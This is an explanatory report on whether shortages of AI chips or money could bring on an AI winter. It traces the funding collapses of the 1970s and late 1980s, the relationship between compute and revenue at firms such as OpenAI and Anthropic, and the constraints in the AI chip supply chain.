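# Chip shortages and the possibility of an AI winter

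## What an AI winter is and how money and chips produce AI progress

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply. Most histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, although the historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, argues that the first never happened. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the usual signs: research funding dries up, researchers keep the term "AI" out of their proposals or invent synonyms for it, industry investment ends, companies shut down pilot projects, and articles appear explaining why the technology failed. These signs reflect funding and attention, not the quality of AI systems, which may or may not keep improving during a winter.

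The two are harder to separate now than they were in the 1980s because AI has become more expensive to improve. Since 2012, developers have improved AI largely by using more compute, which is the amount of calculation available for building or running AI, measured in arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute use has grown about fivefold each year for the models that use the most. Compute comes from specialized chips, which are scarce and expensive, so developers could run short of chips or of the money to buy them.

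Investment in AI is far larger than in earlier booms. Senator cites estimates of around $1 billion in 1985, near the height of the 1980s boom. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, put capital spending on AI (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) at close to $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. AI products are also widely used and do skilled work. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports more than one billion active users in July and says that one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped optimize the software that serves customers, which reduced the cost of serving them by 20 percent.

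### Where the term came from

Most accounts trace the term "AI winter" to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *AI Magazine* printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), and the text settles some points on which later accounts disagree.

Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the session with a worst case. In his scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large US defense program, collapses within five years. Japan's rival Fifth Generation project leads nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for AI. McDermott said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was already in use. It alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow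 a nuclear war. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

Some retellings name the wrong speakers. INDIAai, an Indian government website, names Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky as the two researchers who gave the warning. Schank, also of Yale, was on the panel, but Minsky was not, and his name comes up only in an anecdote about a different event. The other speakers were Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, Ron Ohlander of the US defense research agency DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. The printed text also contains no prediction of the chain reaction that popular accounts attribute to the panel, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

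Schank was worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had little training in the field. He feared that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the company presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the officials who ran the research programs. Public funding for the science would then fall along with private funding for the products.

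John McDermott doubted that disappointed funders would leave. He described four mistaken beliefs they might hold, about what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed, and how often finished systems make mistakes. In each case he expected funders to learn more and carry on. Ohlander expected a "shakeout" among companies but continued government support. Chandrasekaran thought an "AI dusk" was more likely than a winter, with the bubble shrinking instead of bursting. So four of the six speakers, including Drew McDermott, expected something milder than the worst case. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the worst case "was taking place just as described".

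### From money to better models

The basic terms are easiest to see in one example. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a trip.

Long before the traveler's request arrives, OpenAI trains the model by running an enormous number of examples of text and images through a program that gradually adjusts itself to fit them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. When the traveler presses "enter", the finished model runs on the same general kind of chips to produce an itinerary, a process called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

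An AI developer may well use chips that belong to another company. In 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute and rented what it used, according to Epoch AI. The supplier can be a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. It can also be a neocloud, a company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Some firms, such as SpaceX, fit neither description neatly. SpaceX develops AI itself and also rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

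Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the peak performance of a given stock of chips. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

Money from investors and customers buys chips, buildings and electric power, which together supply compute. Developers divide the compute between training, experiments and inference. Training and experiments yield better models, which bring in more revenue, and the revenue helps to buy the next round of chips. OpenAI's chief financial officer described the same cycle in January 2026 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) and supported it with three years of company figures. The figures give compute as the electric power of the data centers and revenue as annualized revenue (recent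 revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year).

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | more than $20 billion |

The two columns rise together, by 9.5 times and about 10 times. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if revenue and expected revenue paid for the compute. Both probably happen. As finance chief of a company that needs investors for its data centers, Friar also has a reason to stress the explanation that favors building more of them.

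Dividing AI compute into "training and inference" leaves out a step that leads to better models. Before the run that produces a named model, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. In a compute shortage, developers could therefore protect a flagship training run for some time by cutting earlier experiments, and much of the damage would be hard to see because it would consist of research that was never done.

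Estimates show that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needed money from investors as well as customers in 2025. Using figures that *The Information* reported near the end of that year, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in total expenses, which left investors to cover a gap of about $5.2 billion. Inference for customers cost about $2.7 billion, and the remaining $1.8 billion of revenue was not enough to pay for the $4.1 billion of compute used in research and development. Since customers paid more than their own inference cost, a loss of investors would have threatened the research first.

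The links between money, chips and AI progress are somewhat loose. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the companies with the most advanced models, so such a company can increase its compute faster than the total supply of chips grows for a while, by taking a larger share. The total is also growing quickly, by 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI notes that companies must plan data centers years before they need them, while models and demand change much faster. Today's compute therefore reflects what investors believed some time ago. Models can also improve without more chips through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same result with less compute.

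### Share prices, funding and technical progress

Talk of an AI "crash" or "bubble" tends to run together three events that need not coincide.

A fall in share prices lowers what investors will pay one another for a stake in a company. The company keeps its cash and can keep running its chips, but new money becomes harder to raise because it must give up a larger stake for the same amount. The fall can also make lenders more cautious and, if it lasts, reduce funding.

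An AI winter is a fall in both funding for AI and interest in it. Less new money goes into chips, data centers, salaries and research. A winter can begin without any fall in share prices, for example when a government closes a program.

AI has stopped improving when the best systems are no longer becoming more capable. Stock indexes and budgets do not measure this directly.

Technology has sometimes kept advancing when funding fell. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, yet Senator uses the internet as his example of a justified boom, in which the technology met or exceeded expectations "with growing pains". In the 1970s governments cut some prominent AI programs, but slides by Haigh show that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Those figures are better evidence that the field grew than that its machines improved. The longer slump after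 the late 1980s is better evidence that progress can continue through a downturn. Work on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, carried on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and Haigh's *Between the Booms* describes a field that became more varied once people lost faith in the methods that had dominated it.

Improvement can also stop while funding continues. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, but airlines kept buying planes.

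### Slowing, stalling and halting

A loss of chips or money could slow, stall or halt progress. Progress slows when new systems still beat old ones but each gain takes longer. It stalls when developers keep working but the best systems barely improve. It halts when the work ends and nobody resumes it.

The time horizon helps distinguish a slowdown, a stall and a halt in AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks at 80 percent success, Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, the successors of a system with an eight-hour horizon would reach 128 hours after 28 months. If each doubling took 14 months instead, they would reach only 32 hours, a large slowdown even though the progress would still impress users. A horizon still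 near eight hours after 28 months would indicate a stall. In a halt, there would be no successors to test because developers would have stopped training them. Research groups would have dissolved, and the old model would still be the best available years later.

Bengio and colleagues include scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), two of which correspond roughly to slowing and stalling. The OECD compares slowing to the discovery of antibiotics, which had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s and continued at a lower rate after researchers had made the easier finds. It compares stalling to the speed of aircraft. None of the scenarios has AI research ending altogether. Bengio and colleagues expect lost funding to cause something closer to slowing: if investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, training compute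 will grow much less than fivefold a year, and further gains will depend more on better methods.

AI progress could appear to stall when it hasn't. Scores on a test stop rising once models have solved nearly all of it. Companies also use some models only internally, so those models may be improving even when public results are flat.

If AI progress did stall, the cause would not be clear from the stall alone. The OECD lists diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources, a large drop in investment and a lack of new ideas as possible causes, and only two of these involve chips or money. The market for compute would help to distinguish them. In a chip shortage, buyers with money wait for chips and rental prices rise. After a loss of funding, buyers cancel orders and rental prices fall. If the methods had reached a limit, developers would at first still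 get their chips and do larger training runs, but the resulting models would be hardly better than the previous ones.

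## Why AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s

AI funding has collapsed in two ways. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few government offices provided almost all the money, so a small number of officials could withdraw it. In the 1980s, money also came from companies buying AI products, and sales collapsed when customers found the products hard to maintain or found that cheaper machines could do the same work.

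### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Funders cut machine translation first. From about 1954, US defense and intelligence agencies paid researchers to write programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. The agencies hoped for text as accurate and readable as an American scientist's own. This goal looked close in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that used a 250-word vocabulary to translate 49 selected Russian sentences into clear English.

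Ten years later, the sponsors had doubts. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. All four read worse than the 1954 sentences. Two printed "onion/bow" for a single Russian word, so the reader had to choose. One translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

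ALPAC based its case mainly on cost. In a reading test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editors could repair the output, but the agencies had to pay them. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for outside translators. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and did better work. It had contracts with about 4,000 translators but used only about 300 in an average month. ALPAC concluded that machine translation had no predictable prospect of becoming useful and that nobody urgently needed it.

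The committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, found from the committee's own figures that the total included conferences, a linguistics project with little connection to translation and, probably, a lot of computer equipment. He estimates that US research on machine translation received $12 million to $13 million, or a little over $1 million a year. Most of that funding ended, and Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, describes the result as the virtual elimination of government support.

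ALPAC did not cause all of the cuts to machine translation. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that sponsors had been losing faith and reducing funds for four or five years. According to Hutchins, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's ended in 1964, before the committee reported. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued after the report, until 1972 and 1975 respectively. The committee had also wanted more money for some research. Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, because reviewers feared that funders would take the criticism of machine translation as applying to the whole field.

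Some users disagreed with the committee. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations, which were no cheaper than human ones but arrived much sooner. The head of Georgetown's project told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years. It did not, and ten years later Troike found that the surviving services relied on research nearly twenty years old. Troike thought that ALPAC had been unfair to the existing systems but that the cut was timely because researchers had largely exhausted the possibilities open to them.

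### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more requests for AI funding. Researchers at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's main AI group, also wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work in AI, for an independent opinion. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (*Communications of the ACM*) that the purpose of this request was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

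Lighthill wrote the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) after two months of reading and interviews. He supported practical automation and computer models of the brain, though he thought both had disappointed. He condemned the work meant to join them into a single science, which consisted of general-purpose programs that saw, talked or solved problems in toy settings such as a table of colored blocks. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He contrasted this prediction with the results of 25 years of research. Chess programs played at the level of English county club players, speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and the best language program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about blocks.

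His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks for a plan by trying every possible sequence of actions, with *n* choices at each of *r* steps, has *n* to the power *r* sequences to check. The table assumes a computer that checks a million sequences per second.

| Steps | Sequences with 10 choices per step | Time to check them all | Sequences with 2 choices per step |
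|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years | about 1 million |

If a search has ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore argued that this combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster machines.

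The council published four replies with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had developed heuristics, or rules of thumb, to deal with it. John McCarthy of Stanford made the same point in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. If a good heuristic leaves two choices worth trying at each step instead of ten, the program can check every 20-step plan in about a second, as the last column of the table shows.

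Lighthill had anticipated this, writing that people had to work out the heuristics separately for each subject, so the intelligence in a successful program was mostly theirs. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet make a program create its own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible. They disagreed mainly about whether machines could learn what they needed to know, and in 1973 neither had the evidence to settle it.

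The other replies were mixed. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill and thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a jumble of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh valued AI chiefly for what it could teach psychologists about human thought. Michie objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Even Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind American work, and he advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once. McCarthy conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and wished that colleagues with grand general schemes would state their hopes more cautiously.

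Lighthill made no costed recommendations, so his report does not show how much money British AI lost. An overview in the report's web edition, written decades later, describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody started another large program until the government's Alvey Programme, which grew out of a 1982 review.

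### DARPA's cuts

The most important funder of AI in the United States was a military agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to Haigh, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA held no formal competition for these grants and did not ask for specific results. The researchers promised a great deal. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization. The laboratories produced useful things, including the programming language Lisp, but nothing close to the machines Simon predicted.

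In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military-funded research to have a direct connection with a military purpose. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA itself to 1973, around the time the agency became DARPA. Lawmakers were worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over universities; they were not passing judgment on AI, and the law affected basic research of every kind. It didn't set a funding level for AI, but it made open-ended grants harder to defend.

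DARPA's speech program is the best-known example of a program that lost its funding. In 1971 the agency began a five-year effort to build systems that would recognize connected speech from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. It hoped that pilots would one day give spoken commands to their aircraft. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, which came closest to the goals, reached them largely because its builders had stored the permitted sentences in advance. It is safest to say that DARPA was disappointed and did not continue the program after the five years ended in 1976. In a common version of the story, the agency felt cheated and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but that date is hard to reconcile with the final demonstrations, which took place in 1976.

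Figures for DARPA's other cuts come mostly from people's memories. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who was at Stanford in the 1970s, told the writer Daniel Crevier that some DARPA staff wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing. He blamed his colleagues' proposals, because each new one had to promise at least as much as the last. His account is good evidence of the mood, but not of the total amount cut. Stanford Research Institute's robot project also lost its ARPA money, and one of its leaders, Peter Hart, moved into expert systems, the technology behind the next boom.

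### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that these events were not an AI winter. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its membership almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent from 1969 to 1978. He also finds that books used the term "artificial intelligence" increasingly often through the 1970s. In his view, the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, and the rest of the field came to treat their memories as its own history.

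SIGART membership is a poor measure of funding. Joining costs an individual very little, while a laboratory contract pays for salaries and a computer. If total funding had fallen by half while membership nearly tripled, funding per member would have fallen by more than 80%, and Haigh's graph would look the same. SIGART also attracted people from other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh's count of the term in books has the same weakness. Its growth stalled in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was at its most generous, so interest and funding can move in different directions.

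Membership figures do not measure progress, but they do show that interest in AI rose in the 1970s. In an AI winter, interest falls as well as funding. Machine translation had its own winter, and British AI came close to one, but for AI as a whole the decade is better described as a period of growth in which a few leading laboratories lost funding.

### Expert systems

The boom of the 1980s grew out of a change in method. Researchers had failed to build a program that could reason through any problem, so they gave programs detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. These programs, called expert systems, contained rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote down the rules the expert seemed to follow, and tested them on sample cases. When the system gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the rules that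 had produced it and asked the expert for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's chief promoter, said that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

The famous success was XCON, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VAX computers. DEC sold the VAX in many configurations, and staff had to turn each order into a complete and compatible list of parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later sat on the 1984 "Dark Ages" panel, wrote XCON to do this, at first with 480 rules. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors noticed, and Hart recalled that new companies were appearing at about one a week.

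The rules had to be updated constantly, because products and procedures kept changing and the systems could not learn. By 1989 DEC had assigned 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Accounts differ on whether the systems saved enough to make this worthwhile. If they saved $40 million a year, that was nearly $700,000 per maintainer. Other accounts give $40 million as the total for six years, or about $113,000 per maintainer per year, perhaps not much more than an engineer cost to employ.

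Expert systems made even less financial sense for smaller companies. They bought the software to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, who were also scarce and whose wages had risen. Haigh considers this the main reason the market failed. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both were sold by startups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle became very large because ordinary businesses could use their product, while the market for expert systems collapsed.

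### Lisp machines

Many AI programs were written in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for the language. Like today's makers of AI chips, they depended on other people's enthusiasm for AI.

General-purpose workstations caught up with Lisp machines, the specialized computers built to run the AI programming language Lisp. Sun Microsystems and others sold workstations to engineers of all kinds, so they could spread development costs over many more buyers. Software companies such as Lucid and Franz then wrote versions of Lisp that ran well on these workstations. By 1987 customers could get similar performance for less money, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, largely disappeared within a year. Most of the specialized companies had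 failed by the early 1990s.

Investors in Lisp machines lost their money because computing had become cheap and plentiful. Lower prices helped people who wanted to run Lisp programs, since researchers could buy more computing with the same budget. A crash among hardware companies can therefore leave AI researchers with more compute. It reduces their compute only if their funding falls faster than prices.

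### The government programs of the 1980s

Governments helped to start the boom and later to end it. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, whose planners wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in television sets and motorcycles, unless the US government funded its own program. Britain and the European Community responded to Japan with research programs called Alvey and ESPRIT, respectively.

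DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. Haigh highlights the plan's assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for wide use and only needed better hardware. The agency also funded faster computers through the program.

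Speech recognition advanced well, but DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and cut AI funding heavily. Wider federal budget cuts added to the pressure, and DARPA shifted its focus to supercomputers for numerical work. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

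Schwartz cut AI before one of its largest benefits appeared. DART, a planning program that came out of the same initiative, helped the US military schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid 30 years of its investment in AI. Even if DARPA overstated the return, a funder who judged AI by its results in 1987 would have missed this benefit.

The second fall in interest was much clearer than the one in the 1970s. Haigh's data show that by 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. The decline did not reach South Korea, where AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

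### Research that continued

Few lines of research stopped completely. Hutchins (2001) relates in *Machine translation over fifty years* that after ALPAC, translation researchers developed systems that relied on human help, as well as tools for translators. ALPAC had favored such tools and had praised a West German military agency that used a computer to print glossaries for particular texts. In a small trial there, translators without the glossaries took 66 percent longer on average.

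Speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere continued their work after DARPA's first speech program ended. They turned to statistical methods that estimated which words best explained a sound, and companies later sold products based on these methods. DARPA had also supported Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vehicles, which continued after the agency's own vehicle project ended.

Work on expert systems continued long after funding collapsed. In 1983 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading. The project moved to a private company in 1994 and eventually reached 30 million rules, but it did not progress as Lenat had planned. A lack of time or computing power does not easily explain this result, because Cyc's builders had decades to work and gained far better computers than they started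 with.

Neural network research took the longest to recover. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with US Navy funding, built perceptrons, simple networks that learned from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of the limits of single-layer networks. Networks with several layers could do more, but nobody yet had a practical way to train them. Most of the field abandoned neural networks, and a leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a training method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Researchers still lacked enough examples and fast enough computers to show what the method could do.

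### The part hardware played

Moravec thought most of his colleagues had misunderstood their problem. In his 1976 essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he compared computers with animal nervous systems and concluded that the computers of the day were millions of times too weak for intelligence. He likened computing power to an aircraft's horsepower. Even an ingenious design won't fly without enough of it, though a clumsy one may fly if it has much more than the minimum.

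If computers double in speed every two years, they take about 40 years to become a million times faster, so researchers starting in 1976 would have waited until 2016. Neural networks broke through slightly earlier, in 2012, when Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games. In a contest to identify objects in pictures, its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The central method had been available for 26 years, and much of the change since then was in the supply of data and compute.

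Lighthill's chess example also supports Moravec to some extent. In 1997, 25 years after Lighthill wrote, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions per second. Faster machines could look only a few moves further ahead, as the combinatorial explosion predicts, but in chess that was enough. Lighthill could still have replied that people had written the rules Deep Blue used to judge positions, and that it could only play chess.

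Moravec's argument is weaker for the methods that funders were paying for. When ALPAC asked Victor Yngve of MIT about machine translation, he replied that the field lacked basic knowledge. He had written elsewhere that a program would have to understand a text to translate it well. A faster computer would still have printed "onion/bow". The Strategic Computing Initiative was close to a direct test of the argument. DARPA paid for better hardware and applied existing methods on a large scale, but most of the applications still disappointed. More compute helped a great deal once researchers had methods that learned from data, but much less while people were writing the rules by hand.

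Slow hardware was therefore an indirect cause of the funding cuts, because it limited the results that researchers could show funders. There was no sudden shortage in either period. The closest case is the British plea for a PDP-10, but Michie explained that he wanted the machine mainly because American AI software ran on it. DEC was willing to sell one, and the difficulty was persuading the research council to pay for it.

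### Conditions shared by the two collapses

Several conditions were present both times. The last column of the table turns each into a question that figures from the present could answer.

| Condition | 1966 to 1976 | 1987 to 1992 | What to check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few payers supplied much of the money | Three US agencies paid for translation research and ARPA for the largest laboratories | DARPA and a Japanese ministry ran major programs, although many companies also bought products | How much AI spending would end if the five largest payers withdrew? |
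| Funders paid for expected results | Agencies waited for usable translation and general intelligence | DARPA and Japan waited for vehicles and machines that could reason | What share of costs do payments from users cover? |
| Useful output required costly human labor | Editors had to correct translations | Specialists had to maintain the rules | Do customers still save money after they pay people to check and correct the work? |
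| Something cheaper did the same job | Human translators cost less than edited machine output | General workstations ran Lisp | Can buyers get the same result for less, and who loses if they switch? |
| Success on chosen tasks did not carry over | Clear translations of 49 sentences led to unreadable scientific articles | A few systems such as XCON did well where most companies struggled | Do AI systems do as well on ordinary work as on published tests? |

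The human labor and the cheaper substitutes probably deserve the most weight, because they affected people who were already using the technology. Inflated promises are a less reliable warning. They came before both collapses, but Haigh notes that computer scientists also made wildly optimistic forecasts about graphics and databases, and that the field eventually surpassed them.

Two cases are also a small sample, and historians study them because they ended badly. A boom could meet most of these conditions and survive, or fail for a reason missing from the table, such as a chip shortage. Computers became faster and cheaper throughout both periods, so neither collapse shows what happens when AI developers have money to spend but cannot get the hardware.

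## Where the supply of AI chips is limited and how fast it can grow

In late 2026, AI developers could not buy all the chips they wanted, although production was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sustaining that rate depends on a few factories and the companies that equip them.

### From an order to a working data center

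Nvidia's B300, one of the leading AI chips of 2025 and 2026, depends on many companies. Nvidia designs the B300 but owns no factory that could make it, so it orders the processor from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' designs). TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimeters across, and builds layers of tiny circuits on it. For each layer, one machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines add material, etch some of it away and inspect the result. After hundreds of these steps, TSMC cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips. Epoch AI assumes this work takes place about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

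TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors, so a dissatisfied customer has almost no alternative. Until recently this mattered less for AI companies because they could outbid phone makers when they needed more wafers. In 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers, while phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest.

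That became harder in 2026. Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported in May that TSMC was running its 3-nanometer lines at more than 100 percent of planned capacity and that customers had booked all of its newer 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. (Each generation of chip manufacturing is named after a length, and smaller is newer.) Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, also use the 3-nanometer process. A new factory for advanced processors takes two to four years or longer to build. TSMC is adding one in Tainan, Taiwan, that should begin volume production in the first half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

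The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. All three had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

TSMC then joins the processor and the memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Its main method for AI chips, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, because an ordinary circuit board could not fit enough connections into the space. This step comes about eight weeks before shipment, and the memory has to be there when it begins. TSMC has expanded packaging much faster than anyone can expand wafer production, partly by buying an old display factory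 and converting it. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI, relying on industry analysts, puts it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much. Packaging was still in short supply in July 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of TSMC's call with investors.

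The package sits on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main suppliers, and Ajinomoto, also of Japan, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in substrates. New AI chips have larger packages, which need larger and more complex substrates. In September, *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026) found that the machines for making substrates were becoming harder to get than the materials.

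Assemblers such as Foxconn mount the packages on boards and build them into racks, which can hold 72 chips each. Optical parts turn electrical signals into light so that the racks can exchange data, and the lasers in these parts come from a few specialists, including Lumentum and Coherent. An assembler can often add a production line within months, but a substrate factory takes about two years to build. It is harder to judge how scarce these parts were, because Epoch AI's estimates of component supply leave out servers and networking equipment.

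Finally, the racks need a building and electricity. AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of data centers to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt US site one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the site's lifetime. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less. Owners can therefore afford expensive ways of getting power sooner, such as running their own gas turbines. Huxiu describes power as the main limit in 2024 and 2025 and chips as the main limit since then. In January 2026, TSMC's managers also said that their wafers were now scarcer than power, because the large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years ahead, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A Stanford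 course site instead names energy as the bottleneck because its supply grows most slowly, at 15 percent a year. But slow growth doesn't necessarily make energy the bottleneck, because AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity and can take more of it from other users, as it once did with wafers.

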